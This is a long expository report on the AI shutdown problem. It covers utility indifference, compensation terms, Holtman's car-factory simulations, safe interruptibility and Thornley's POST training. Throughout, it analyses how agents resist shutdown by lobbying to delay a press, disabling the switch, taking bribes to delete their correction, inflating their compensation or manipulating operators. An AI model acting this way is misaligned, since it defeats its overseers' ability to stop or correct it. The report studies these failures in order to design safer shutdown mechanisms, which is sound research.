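The off-switch game is meant to give an agent a reason to want its overseers to decide whether it shuts down. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed leaving the agent's goals alone and removing its stake in that decision. If the agent does equally well by its own standard either way, it has nothing to gain by resisting.

### Armstrong's detonator

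Armstrong imagined an AI whose motives nobody fully understands. A person sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the AI at the first sign that it is turning against humanity. An AI that planned to defect would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. But if it valued being blown up exactly as much as defecting successfully, these precautions would only complicate its plan. Armstrong reasoned that it would most likely defect without them, and the person could then destroy it.

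Designers who knew how much utility the AI expected from defecting could set the utility of destruction to match, but they would do better to make defection worthless. Armstrong wanted a method for utility functions too complicated to understand. He used a random event X that comes out as 1 or 0, where 1 sets off the explosives. Take all the possible worlds that share the same history up to X. Let U₁ be their average utility if X comes out as 1, and U₀ their average utility if it comes out as 0. Armstrong left the utility u of each X = 0 world unchanged and gave each X = 1 world the new utility

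v = u − U₁ + U₀

The average of u over the X = 1 worlds is U₁, so the average of v over those worlds is U₀, the same as in the X = 0 worlds. The AI therefore gains nothing by changing the probability of X. It still ranks the X = 1 worlds in the same order, because the formula shifts their utilities by the same amount.

Armstrong preferred X to be something the AI could not predict, like a quantum measurement. If the AI became certain that X would be 1, there would be no X = 0 worlds left to average over, and the formula would divide zero by zero. An off switch controlled by people could have this problem, because a guardian might be able to predict what its overseers will do.

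### The compensation term

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which Armstrong co-wrote, applied the idea to a shutdown button. The agent takes an action, a₁. The programmers then press the button or leave it alone, and the agent sees which they did before taking a second action, a₂. For the guardian, a₁ could be proposing to close the laboratories, disabling the switch or arguing with the overseers, and a₂ could be closing the laboratories or shutting down.

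The programmers supply two utility functions. The normal one, U_N, is their first attempt to state their goals and may contain mistakes. The other, U_S, rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into a single function with five properties:

1. The agent has a reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent a press.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
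4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goals.

The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. This fails because the agent will usually expect more utility from one function than from the other. Suppose that L = G, so the guardian expects 0.98G from closing the laboratories, and that the overseers' decision carries no information about the attack. Let U_S give 0.1G for shutting down and nothing for any other final action. If the guardian thinks a press is 50 per cent likely, it expects 0.5 × 0.98G + 0.5 × 0.1G = 0.54G. Now suppose that arguing with the overseers would lower its expected normal utility from 0.98G to 0.96G but cut the chance of a press to 10 per cent. If it argues, it expects 0.9 × 0.96G + 0.1 × 0.1G, or about 0.87G, so it argues.

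If shutting down were worth 2G instead, the guardian would want the overseers to press the switch. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent that could not reach its own button might do harm on purpose so that people would press it.

Their solution is to add a compensation term to U_S. They call it f, but other writers use θ, as this report will from now on. (It has nothing to do with the θ in Carey's game.)

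θ = E[U_N, given no press] − E[U_S, given a press]

Both averages depend on the agent's first action. In the guardian's case θ is 0.98G − 0.1G = 0.88G, which makes the two cases equal:

| | Nobody presses the switch | The overseers press the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Without compensation | 0.98G | 0.1G |
| With θ = 0.88G | 0.98G | 0.1G + 0.88G = 0.98G |

The guardian now loses by arguing with the overseers, because it would get 0.96G in either case, compared with 0.98G if it kept quiet. Soares and colleagues prove that their agent will never give up any normal utility just to change the probability of a press.

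The compensation doesn't stop the guardian from shutting down. Once the overseers have pressed the switch, it receives the 0.88G whatever it does next. Shutting down brings its total to 0.98G, while closing the laboratories anyway would leave it with 0.88G.

The design has the first property. It also has the fifth in one sense, because the agent pursues its normal goals exactly as if it believed nobody would press the button. It lacks the fourth, because θ makes up for anything the agent expects to lose under U_S, including the penalty for building machines that ignore shutdown commands. The agent can also still have reasons to interfere with the button, so the proof doesn't establish the second and third properties.

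### Managing the news

The trouble comes from the words "given no press" in the formula for θ. Because of them, the agent averages over the cases in which nobody presses the button, and it can influence which cases those are.

Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. But it could build a mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent now expects 10. It builds the arm, even though the coin is as likely to land tails as before. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news", a phrase the philosopher David Lewis used to criticise evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it would be evidence of.

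A guardian might take reckless risks for the same reason. Suppose it can close the laboratories with a careful raid that works 95 per cent of the time but takes 0.01G to prepare, or with a rough raid that needs no preparation and works half the time. A failed raid gains nothing, so the careful raid is worth about 0.92G and the rough one 0.49G. But if the guardian can also build a device that presses its off switch when the raid fails, an unpressed switch would mean that the raid had worked. The guardian would then value the rough raid at 0.98G and the careful one at 0.97G, and would choose the rough one.

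The agent may also want to stop people from pressing the button after good news. If it realised they would shut it down after an event it considered very good, it would have a reason to change their minds.

The alternative is to base θ on what the press causes, by asking what the guardian would have gained in the same situation if nobody had pressed the switch. After a failed raid, the laboratories are open whether or not the device presses the switch, so the guardian gets no credit for a success that didn't happen. The rough raid is worth 0.49G with or without the device, and the guardian chooses the careful one. Armstrong's original formula is similar, because it compares only worlds with the same history up to the event.

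This calculation also works when the overseers' decision carries information. Suppose they stop 5 per cent of justified closures and all unjustified ones. Closing the laboratories would still be worth 0.66G after a press, so θ brings the guardian's total in those cases up to 0.66G. If they don't press, the attack is certainly real and closing the laboratories is worth G. The guardian expects a press about 6 per cent of the time, so leaving the switch working is worth 0.98G on average, exactly the same as disabling it and acting at once. The guardian's total is lower after a press only because those cases include the false alarms.

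Soares and colleagues thought reasoning of this kind might solve the problem but left the details to later work. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes an attempt by Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor that uses a tool from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation. The agent imagines someone setting the button to "pressed" or "not pressed" from outside, regardless of what would normally lead to a press. It then has no reason to tie the button to a coin or a raid. The entry says the consequences are still unclear. Such an agent ignores real connections between the button and the rest of the world, so it might treat the actual world as almost impossible.

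### Holtman's correction for many steps

A real guardian would take many actions, and the value of staying on would change as the guardian learned more. If its confidence rose from 0.99 to 0.999, closing the laboratories would be worth 0.998G. A compensation of 0.88G set on the first day would then be 0.018G too small, and the guardian would again have a reason to avoid being switched off.

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, solves this by having the agent calculate the compensation at the moment of the press. His correction function is

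f = V_N − V_S

V_N is the total future reward the agent would expect from that moment on if it went on working under its normal reward function. V_S is the total it expects under the reward function that applies after a press. Each term removes a different incentive:

- V_N pays the agent for the normal reward it loses, so it has no reason to prevent the press.
- Subtracting V_S cancels what the agent will earn after the press, so those earnings give it no reason to seek the press or put it off.

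For the more confident guardian, the correction is 0.998G − 0.1G = 0.898G.

Holtman's formula also avoids dividing by zero. When he simulated the 2015 version, his agent could predict with certainty that the button would be pressed, so there were no cases without a press to average over. He substituted zero for the undefined value, and the agent lobbied to delay the press. His own formula starts from the actual state of the world when the button is pressed, so it still works if the agent predicted the press.

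Holtman tested the correction on a simulated agent that runs a car factory. The agent earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six steps people will press a button to end petrol production, and from then on the agent loses 2 points for each petrol car. In any step it can make one fewer car and lobby for the button to be pressed earlier or later. Without the correction it lobbied for delay, and when one round of lobbying could postpone the press by two steps, it delayed the press until the simulation ended. With the correction it never lobbied, however effective lobbying was.

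Holtman also gave his agents a gamble that would double car production for one step if they won and stop it if they lost. A mechanical arm pressed the button after a loss. The agent with the 2015 formula gambled even when its chance of winning was only 30 per cent. Holtman's agent ignored the arm and gambled only when its chance was at least 50 per cent. But it didn't object to the arm, so it would accept one that came with a good gamble.

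More generally, tiny advantages can sway an indifferent agent. In another simulation, Holtman's agent could press the button itself or disable it. If these actions cut car production in that step by 1 per cent, the agent took neither. If they raised production by 1 per cent, it took one or the other, and if they left production unchanged, it had no preference.

Holtman therefore recommends making the button hard to tamper with. For example, a control centre could keep sending the agent signed messages giving it permission to continue. If the messages stopped, the agent would act as if the button had been pressed. To disable this switch, a guardian would have to break the encryption or steal the key.

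Holtman's agent often acts as if it believes the button will never be pressed. In one run, it spent the last step before the press building a better petrol line, which it never got to use. But Holtman warns that it is only roughly right to say the agent believes this. Its calculations include an exact prediction of when the press will come, which sometimes affects what it does. For instance, as long as a press is possible, the agent protects its post-press reward function from changes that would alter its later behaviour. It would have no reason to do this if it thought nobody would press the button. An indifferent guardian could likewise predict correctly when its overseers would switch it off, while planning most of its work as if they wouldn't.

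Holtman proves that a version of his agent accepts correction in a wide range of simplified worlds. For the fourth property, he assumes that advanced agents will have their own reasons to build machines they can stop.

### Later variants and learning agents

Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) adapted his idea to agents that learn new values, so that they would neither resist the change nor encourage it. Armstrong and O'Rourke's *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) brought several such methods together. Their example is a robot that gives wristbands to concertgoers who are old enough to drink and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. If it earns rewards for both jobs, it gives everyone a wristband so that it can serve more drinks.

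One remedy is to give the robot a corrective reward when it changes jobs, equal to the reward it would have expected from continuing the first job minus the reward it expects from the second. The robot then has no reason to hand out extra wristbands so that it can serve more drinks later. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that this correction isn't stable, because the robot would lose nothing by deleting it. They suggest leaving a small fraction of the second job's reward uncancelled, which should make the correction more stable.

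Another remedy is for humans to check the identity documents of a random 1 per cent of the concertgoers and base the robot's reward for serving drinks only on those people. The robot can't affect whom the humans check or how old anyone is, so it gains nothing by handing out wristbands to minors.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also explain why an indifferent agent can act as if it held a false belief. Suppose an agent receives a fixed payoff whenever a coin lands heads. It will bet on tails at any odds, because losing the bet makes no difference to its payoff. In the same way, an agent whose payoff is fixed whenever someone presses its switch will plan as if nobody will ever press it. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* finds more generally that no agent can reliably be indifferent to an event such as shutdown and also bet sensibly whenever its options don't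 change the probability of that event.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) creates indifference by editing the world model that the agent uses for planning. Removing every source of reward from the model would make the agent indifferent to both its off switch and its job, so designers have to find edits that leave it useful.

An agent that learns by trial and error might come to avoid interruptions without reasoning about them, because it earns less reward when people interrupt it. *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarises work by Laurent Orseau and Armstrong on preventing this. They proved that some learning methods already ignore interruptions and that others need only a small change to do so.

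Q-learning, a standard learning method, ignores interruptions because it values each situation by the best action available there, even if an interruption stops the agent from taking that action. Sarsa, a related method, learns from what the agent actually does next, so the agent can learn to avoid situations in which people often interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong's change to Sarsa makes the agent learn as if the interruption hadn't happened.

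Arbital cautions that this works because these methods have a blind spot that a more general intelligence would probably not share. Orseau and Armstrong did not consider agents that can modify themselves or that know being switched off will prevent them from reaching their goals. A guardian able to plan a raid on a network of laboratories would know this.

### Shutdown without trust or doubt

In the off-switch game, the guardian treats a press of the switch as evidence about its plan. Indifference works even if the guardian has no doubts about the plan and doesn't trust its overseers. Even at p = 1, with overseers who sometimes stop justified closures, an indifferent guardian gets G whether or not they press the switch. It would leave the switch working even if they decided by tossing a coin.

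Indifference can also work when the agent's goals are wrong. With a correctly calculated compensation term, Carey's faulty robot would expect as much utility from stopping as from its harmful action, and the order to stop would succeed. Armstrong's original aim was to control an AI whose utility function nobody understood. The programmers still have to define shutdown properly in U_S, which Soares and colleagues consider a hard problem in itself. An agent halfway through constructing a building, for example, might endanger people nearby if it stopped all its machinery at once.

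A commenter on the Arbital entry objected that indifference treats only the symptoms. The commenter had thought corrigibility research aimed to build an agent that has a kind of intellectual humility and accepts correction because it might be mistaken. An indifferent guardian, however, can be completely sure that its overseers are making a terrible mistake and still let them switch it off.

The compensation also exists only in the guardian's calculations. If the overseers decide by tossing a coin, they halve the real expected benefit of having a guardian, but the guardian still calculates a value of 0.98G. It therefore has no reason to make even a small effort to show them its evidence before they decide. Its designers would have to make informing the overseers part of its normal job.

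## Whether indifference holds when the guardian expects catastrophe

### Why the size of the threat cancels out

In the off-switch game, a larger threat could make a guardian stop deferring. Exact compensation removes this effect. After the switch is pressed, the compensation term θ brings the guardian's total utility up to what it expected without a press, so anything that makes staying on more valuable raises θ by the same amount.

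Suppose that one unit of utility is one life, a needless closure does 1,000 units of harm, and the guardian gets 100 units for shutting down after a press. At p = 0.99:

| Gain from stopping a real attack (G) | Expected utility if nobody presses | θ | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 980 | 880 | 980 |
| 1 million | 989,990 | 989,890 | 989,990 |
| 8 billion | 7,919,999,990 | 7,919,999,890 | 7,919,999,990 |

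In every row, the guardian does equally well whether or not the overseers press the switch. This remains true if the threat is existential, although the numbers change.

The compensation makes up for what the guardian loses when the switch is pressed, but not for what it loses while waiting for the overseers to decide. Suppose their decision tells the guardian nothing about the attack, and 2 per cent of real attacks begin before they make it. With L = G, a guardian that waits expects about 0.96G, while one that acts at once expects 0.98G. It would therefore leave its switch working but start closing laboratories immediately, and the overseers would have to press the switch before it finished. Indifference gives the guardian no reason to wait, so designers who want it to ask first must forbid it to close laboratories without approval.

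The stakes also matter if a garbled signal leaves the guardian unsure whether anyone has pressed the switch. Stopping earns the shutdown reward if the press was real, but forfeits the whole expected gain from closing the laboratories if it wasn't. With G at 1 million and a reward of 100, the guardian would stop only if it was about 99.99 per cent sure that the press was real. With a reward of 1 million, 50 per cent would be enough. Designers can safely raise the reward because θ subtracts it again, so a larger reward doesn't give the guardian a reason to seek shutdown.

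*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) proves that indifference can produce obedience under certain conditions, and its proof needs a similar adjustment. It penalises the agent for continuing after a shutdown order, and the penalty must exceed an amount proportional to the largest expected utility at stake. A penalty set for ordinary emergencies might be too small for a threat to everyone.

### A small gain from avoiding the switch

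A guardian with exact compensation is indifferent to whether its off switch is pressed, but it may still care about side effects of keeping the switch. Carey shows that even a small effect can decide what it does. In his example, the faulty robot now has a hard-coded shutdown but can take a detour on which nobody can order it to stop.

Carey first tries giving the robot a large reward for shutting down. This stops the faulty robot, but it also makes a robot without faults shut down instead of doing its job, so the human gains nothing.

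He then tries a simple form of indifference. If the robot shuts down, it gets as much utility as it would have expected from carrying on once it had reached the point where the human could stop it. The result depends on whether the detour brings a trivial loss or a trivial gain:

| Effect of the detour on the robot's utility | What the faulty robot does | Human's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial loss | Goes where she can stop it, and stops when told | 0.9 |
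| Trivial gain | Takes the detour and does the harmful action | Negative, whatever she orders |

Carey considers a gain from disabling the switch just as realistic as a loss, because a robot might find another use for the switch's hardware or computing power. If the guardian could speed up its raid slightly by taking over the processor that runs its switch, and this raised the expected value of closing the laboratories from 0.98G to 0.9801G, it would prefer to disable the switch.

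The size of the threat matters again, because a faster raid is worth more when more lives depend on it. If the guardian loses 10 units by breaking into the switch, it won't do so to gain 0.0001G when G is 1,000, because that gain is only 0.1 units. Once G passes 100,000, the gain exceeds 10 units and the guardian breaks in. Holtman's advice to make the switch hard to tamper with therefore works only if the difficulty increases along with the stakes.

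Carey also considers giving the robot a reward equal to whatever it would have expected from avoiding shutdown altogether, including any gain from the detour. If designers could keep that reward exactly right, the robot would be indifferent, but then nothing would determine which action it chose. They could tell it to break ties in the human's favour, but Carey objects that such a robot is indifferent between shutting down and its best alternative whenever it is able to shut down. It would therefore defer to the human at every such point, and whenever its actions could change the chance of a shutdown, which defeats the purpose of giving it autonomy.

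A narrower rule would avoid some of this. The guardian could follow its own plans but, among equally good ones, choose one that leaves the switch alone. Holtman uses such a rule in his proofs, where the agent picks an action that leaves its reward function unchanged if one of its best actions does so. But the rule applies only to exact ties, so the guardian would still disable the switch for a gain of 0.0001G.

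An outsider could offer such a gain deliberately. In one of Holtman's simulations, a creature he calls the Bribal Cat offers the car-factory agent extra petrol cars if it deletes its compensation formula. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, and then lobbied to delay the button press. When Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the reward function, the agent refused 5,004 cars but accepted 5,006.

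A guardian might accept anything that helped it prevent a catastrophe, such as the location of the pathogen. That information would be worth more in a larger emergency, so a large enough threat would make any fixed penalty too small. Holtman warns against simply setting an enormous penalty, because the agent might then spend heavily on protecting its reward function from unlikely hazards such as giant meteorites. It would also pay off anyone who threatened to alter the function, even if the threat was barely credible.

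### Errors in the compensation

Small errors in θ have a similar effect. Suppose θ is too low by a fraction d of G, and the overseers will certainly press the switch unless the guardian prevents it. Preventing the press then raises the guardian's utility by d × G. If tampering lowers its utility by 10 units, the guardian does better by resisting when d × G is more than 10. The thresholds below are this report's own calculations.

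| Shortfall in θ, as a share of G | Resistance pays once G exceeds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100 |
| 1% | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 100,000 |

If the overseers are 50 per cent likely to press, each threshold doubles. For an attack that could kill 8 billion people, if each life counts as one unit and the overseers are certain to press, the shortfall would have to stay below about one part in 800 million.

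A fixed θ would soon fail this standard. With L = G, the expected value of closing the laboratories is (2p − 1)G. One new sensor reading could raise the guardian's confidence p from 0.99 to 0.9905, which would leave θ too small by 0.1 per cent of G.

Holtman shows that if designers set the agent's reward after the button press in advance, they must set it precisely to keep the agent indifferent to when the press happens. His car-factory agent earned 2 points for each petrol car before the press. If it would earn 1.5 points for each electric car afterwards, it lobbied to delay the press, and if it would earn 2.5, it lobbied to bring the press forward. It left the timing alone when the reward for an electric car was also exactly 2.

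Designers might want a separate, simpler program to calculate θ so that they could check the calculation. But it could miss evidence that the guardian can interpret. If the program estimated the chance of an attack at 0.95 while the guardian estimated it at 0.99, the program would set the value of staying on at 0.90G instead of 0.98G. The shortfall of 0.08G would make resistance worthwhile once G exceeded 125.

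Holtman's method closes this gap because it relies on the agent's current beliefs, which don't have to be true. If the guardian overestimates the danger, it overestimates both the value of staying on and the compensation for being switched off by the same amount.

The calculation still has to be precise. Holtman reports that rounding errors in the first version of his simulator delayed the button press by one step in a few runs. Many computer programs store numbers in a 32-bit format that keeps only about seven significant digits. In that format, a figure near 8 billion can be off by up to 256 units, far more than the 10 units the guardian loses by tampering in this example.

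If θ is too high, the guardian gains by being shut down. An excess of 0.1 per cent would make pressing the switch worth an extra 0.001G to the guardian, which might close a harmless laboratory to provoke a shutdown. It could do this even during a real attack, because the extra 0.001G would outweigh the small harm of a needless closure.

Holtman found that an agent might inflate its own compensation. His formula subtracts V_S, the reward expected by an imaginary agent that has only the reward function used after the press. In one simulated world, the real agent could build a device that would slow electric car production if it ever detected that imaginary agent. The device would never go off, because the real agent keeps its full reward function after the press, but it would lower V_S and so raise the compensation.

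The agent built the device and lobbied for an earlier press. Holtman's improved formula removes the incentive by calculating V_S as if the full reward function were still in place, so the device would have nothing to detect.

### What the guardian leaves running

Even with a perfect θ, the guardian mostly plans as if nobody will press the switch, so it has little reason to prepare for a press. A commenter on the forum post *AI indifference through utility manipulation* warned against getting the same effect by making an AI certain that an event would never happen. If the event then happened, the AI would know that something impossible had occurred.

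Suppose the guardian installs locks that automatically seal any laboratory placing a suspicious order. A remote link for turning the locks off would take time to build and reduce the plan's expected value by 0.001G. A handover plan for the overseers would reduce it by another 0.002G. Neither brings any benefit if nobody presses the switch. The guardian expects 0.98G without them and 0.977G with them, so it leaves both out.

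When the overseers press the switch, the guardian shuts down as promised, but the locks it left running keep sealing laboratories, and nobody knows which freezers hold dangerous material. A penalty in U_S for leaving machines running wouldn't have prevented this, because θ cancels the penalty. Carey and Everitt say that shutdown should ideally end an agent's influence on the world and responsibly return control to the user.

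Holtman observed similar neglect in his car factory example. The agent was going to lose its ability to make electric cars, which it could prevent by making one fewer car. It did nothing because it would need electric cars only after the button press, and the factory eventually stood idle. Holtman fixed this by penalising the agent whenever its expected reward after a press fell below a set minimum. The penalty doesn't depend on when the press comes, so it gives the agent no reason to lobby.

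With this penalty, the agent also stopped building a second petrol assembly line that it couldn't shut down. But it would still have been willing to build an unstoppable machine that made only engines, because the reward function counted only finished cars. A guardian's designers would likewise struggle to list everything it might leave running.

What counts as part of the agent can also be unclear. Holtman imagines a hobby club that the agent pays to build petrol engines. The agent should presumably stop paying after a press, but Holtman asks whether it has a right to disband the club. Similarly, a guardian might have persuaded local volunteers to guard the laboratories, and they might refuse to leave when the guardian shuts down.

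Holtman also tried giving the agent only 90 per cent of the compensation, so that what happened after the press would affect its choices a little. The agent then chose an assembly line that it could stop, but it also lobbied a little to delay the press. If the guardian's full compensation θ is 0.88G, a 10 per cent cut leaves it short by 0.088G, and giving up 10 units to prevent a press becomes worthwhile once G exceeds about 114.

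Carey and Everitt set out what must be true for indifference to work. They call a human vigilant if she orders a shutdown whenever the information she has makes that the better choice. Their Proposition 16 has four conditions:

1. If the agent chooses its best plan on the assumption that no shutdown order will come, the human remains vigilant.
2. After any such plan, the agent can still shut down completely, along with any subagents.
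3. Whatever the agent does, there is some chance that she orders a shutdown and some chance that she doesn't.
4. Whatever the agent does, shutting it down leaves her no worse off on average than a neutral level of zero.

If all four hold and the penalty for disobedience is large enough, an indifferent agent obeys any shutdown order that it might actually receive. The conditions do much of the work, and a guardian could easily break them:

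- It might take over the overseers' staff to trace deliveries and keep them so busy that they miss clear signs that they should press the switch. That breaks the first condition.
- The locks without a remote link break the second.
- A guardian that can predict its overseers perfectly breaks the third.
- If health agencies close their own monitoring because the guardian does it better, switching it off could leave people worse off than if nobody had built it. That breaks the fourth.

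Carey and Everitt want the fourth condition because an agent could otherwise avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. An indifferent guardian has no motive to protect itself this way, but it might still become indispensable by being useful. This danger doesn't appear in the running example because the example sets the value of shutdown to zero.

They also give an example in which the first condition fails. An AI system's operator is equally likely to want it shut down or left running. If the system leaves her alone, she orders a shutdown exactly when she wants one. If it manipulates her, she may fail to give the order.

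Manipulating the human increases the system's normal reward, so an indifferent system does it and then obeys whatever she says. In the worst case, she wants a shutdown but doesn't ask for one, and she loses 4. Her expected utility is −1/4, compared with 0 if the system had shut down.

Carey and Everitt also examine causal indifference, in which an agent prepares for both a press and no press but treats their probabilities as beyond its control. Causal indifference would give the guardian a reason to build the remote link if the penalty for leaving the locks running was more than 0.001G. It also weakens the second condition, because the agent now needs only some plan that keeps shutdown possible. But such an agent still manipulates the operator, because doing so increases its normal reward.

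### Infinite stakes

All these calculations assume finite expected utilities. A guardian that counted every life humanity might ever contain could have an infinite expected utility. Suppose it gives a probability of 1/2 to a future with 2 trillion lives, 1/4 to one with 4 trillion, 1/8 to one with 8 trillion, and so on without end. Each possibility adds a trillion lives to the expected total, so the total is infinite.

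If staying on has an infinite expected value and shutting down has a finite one, θ is infinite. The guardian's total after a press is then infinite whatever it does, so the reward for shutting down gives it no reason to do so. If both expected values are infinite, θ is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. The guardian could add up only a limited number of possibilities, but the result would depend on how many it included. A hundred possibilities give 100 trillion lives, and two hundred give 200 trillion.

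An ordinary utility maximiser has this problem too, because it can't rank two plans that both have infinite expected value. Carey and Everitt avoid it by allowing each variable in their model only finitely many values. Holtman's simulated agent also has finite expectations. It makes at most 20 points a step with its original factory and weights each step at 90 per cent of the one before, so even an endless run would be worth no more than 200 points.

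Designers could put an upper limit on the guardian's utility, which would make θ finite again. But a very high limit would require a very precise θ. If the guardian could have 10¹⁵ units at stake and tampering still reduced its utility by 10 units, θ would have to be accurate to one part in 100 trillion.

### The price of a working switch

If the designers solve all these problems, the guardian will stand down even if it is right about the attack. If the overseers wrongly stop 5 per cent of justified closures, then at p = 0.99 their mistakes lose about 0.05G per alarm on average. For an attack that could kill 8 billion people, that is an expected loss of nearly 400 million lives, which the guardian has no incentive to prevent.

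Thorstad uses the term "safety tax" for performance that designers give up to make a system safer. He argues that designers need to know where resistance to shutdown comes from and how strong it is before they can judge whether the added safety is worth the lost performance. For a guardian, much of the tax comes from overseers switching it off by mistake, so more reliable overseers would reduce it.

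The guardian may also fail to protect its switch from the attacker it was built to stop. Anyone planning to release a pathogen would want the guardian switched off first. If θ depends only on whether someone presses the switch, the guardian gets the same compensation when an attacker presses it, so it won't give up even 0.001G to guard the switch. Arbital's entry on utility indifference says that the AI should want to preserve the switch and what it does, but compensation alone doesn't make it want to. Carey and Everitt note that indifferent agents have no incentive to ensure that the instructions they receive are correct.

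Withholding compensation for hostile presses of the switch would give the guardian a reason to resist them. But the guardian would then have to decide which presses were hostile, and it might conclude that overseers who stopped it during an attack were working for the attackers. Having people outside the guardian's control protect the switch would be safer.

Holtman suggests a switch that stops the agent when signed permission messages stop arriving. An attacker couldn't forge these messages but might be able to block them, which would shut the guardian down. Requiring a signed order to stop would prevent this, but then an attacker who cut the overseers' communications could keep them from stopping a faulty guardian.

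The argument for accepting these risks is that a switch offers no protection against the guardian's errors if it works only when the guardian agrees. Carey describes a shutdown button as a safeguard for when every other assurance has failed, including that the system listens to its operators.

Whether the protection is worthwhile depends on how much the overseers trust the alarm. If they stop all needless closures and 5 per cent of justified ones, and L = G, a working switch is worth having whenever they put the chance of a real attack below about 95 per cent. Suppose, as before, that one guardian in ten always reports 0.99, so the overseers put the chance at about 52 per cent. They expect about 0.50G with a working switch and only about 0.05G if the guardian can ignore it.

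The case for the switch is weaker when an attack would be much worse than a needless closure. With G = 100L and the same error rates, the switch is worth having only if the overseers put the chance of a real attack below about 17 per cent. But L covers the harm from only one needless closure, and a faulty guardian that nobody could stop might do far more.

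## Designs in which the size of the threat does not count

Utility indifference makes two quantities equal, and they must match more exactly as the threat grows. Other designs avoid the need for this match by dropping an assumption that leads a goal-directed agent to resist shutdown. They are meant to make a guardian that is 99 per cent sure of an attack leave its switch alone, whether a thousand or 8 billion lives are at stake.

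### Preferences between histories of equal length

Thornley's theorem concerns an agent that can change the chance that someone presses its shutdown button. Suppose that chance is 50 per cent if the guardian leaves the button alone, 10 per cent if it tries to prevent a press and 90 per cent if it tries to cause one. With L = G, staying on is worth 0.98G and being off is worth 0. Leaving the button alone is then worth 0.49G, trying to prevent a press 0.88G and trying to cause one 0.10G.

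One of the theorem's six assumptions, which Thorstad lists as Monotonicity, is that the agent prefers a higher chance of whichever prospect it likes better. Even a slight preference for staying on or for shutdown therefore makes it interfere with the button. Benavoli and colleagues describe the other half of Thornley's result, that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. Utility indifference aims to make the agent value staying on and shutdown exactly equally, so a side benefit of 0.0001G is enough to make it prefer one of them.

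Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have no preference between shutting down earlier and later, so designers don't have to balance the utilities of the two to create a tie. POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories. A trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down, and its length is how long the agent runs. A POST guardian prefers stopping the attack to not stopping it when both trajectories end on day 30, but it has no preference between a trajectory that ends on day 10 and one that ends on day 30, however many lives the longer one saves.

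This lack of preference differs from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever one adds a pound to its salary, but someone who can't rank them may still be unable to choose after the extra pound. Similarly, improving a 30-day history leaves it 30 days long, so the guardian still doesn't prefer it to the 10-day one.

Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies a rule he calls Neutrality+, under which the agent maximises expected utility but ignores the probabilities of the different lengths. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, explain that such an agent acts as if it were certain that it could not affect those probabilities. Suppose blocking the switch uses up 0.001G whether or not the guardian survives. An ordinary maximiser would still block it, because blocking is worth 0.88G and leaving the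 switch alone is worth 0.49G. The Neutrality+ guardian calculates as if the chance of a press were 50 per cent whatever it does, so it values blocking at only 0.489G and leaves the switch alone. Every figure is a multiple of G, so a larger threat doesn't change the choice.

The rule stops the guardian from sacrificing value to avoid shutdown, but not from disabling the switch for some other benefit, and the size of the threat still affects whether it does that. If taking over the switch's processor speeds up the raid and raises its value from 0.98G to 0.9801G, the guardian counts half of that gain, or 0.00005G. If breaking into the processor loses 10 units, the guardian breaks in once G exceeds 200,000.

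The guardian may also hurry. Suppose a careful raid takes six hours and is worth 0.93G if finished, while a rough one takes minutes and is worth 0.49G. If there is a 60 per cent chance that the overseers will interrupt the careful raid, and an interrupted raid gains nothing, the careful raid's expected value is only 0.37G and the guardian chooses the rough one. An indifferent guardian would choose the careful raid because it plans as if nobody will press the switch. Like the indifferent guardian, this guardian has no reason to wait for permission.

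### Training agents not to care how long they run

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained simple agents this way in gridworlds, small grids where an agent moves around collecting coins. Cullen and colleagues extended the work to neural networks and tested them in gridworlds that were not used in training. Each run ends after a fixed number of steps unless the agent moves onto a button that delays shutdown.

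The agent plays the same gridworld 32 times in a row. Its reward for a coin is the coin's value divided by the most it could collect in a run of the length it chose, multiplied by

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k)

Here i is the number of the current run, n is how often the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ was 0.9 in the gridworlds. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent has chosen the long one in three of its first four runs. On the fifth run, a perfect long run earns 0.9 and a perfect short run earns about 1.11, so the agent does better by switching. Dividing by the maximum means that a long run full of valuable coins earns no more than a short run with a single low-value one.

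Cullen and colleagues measured two things. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality measures how evenly it divides its runs between the two lengths, from 0 if it always picks the same one to 1 for an even split. They compared agents trained with this reward to agents rewarded only for coins, using two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C:

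| Algorithm and reward | Usefulness in new gridworlds | Neutrality in new gridworlds |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, coins only | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, new reward | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, coins only | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, new reward | 0.742 | 0.769 |

A neutrality of 0.75 corresponds to a split of roughly 21 to 79, so these agents chose at random but not evenly. Their higher usefulness surprised Cullen and colleagues, who suspect that random choice keeps an agent from fitting its training examples too closely. Agents rewarded only for coins did better in the gridworlds they had trained on.

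They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the task. In 1,000 new scenarios, it chose the short option with the most coins 564 times and the long option with the most coins the other 436 times. When trained only to collect coins, the same model chose the long option every time.

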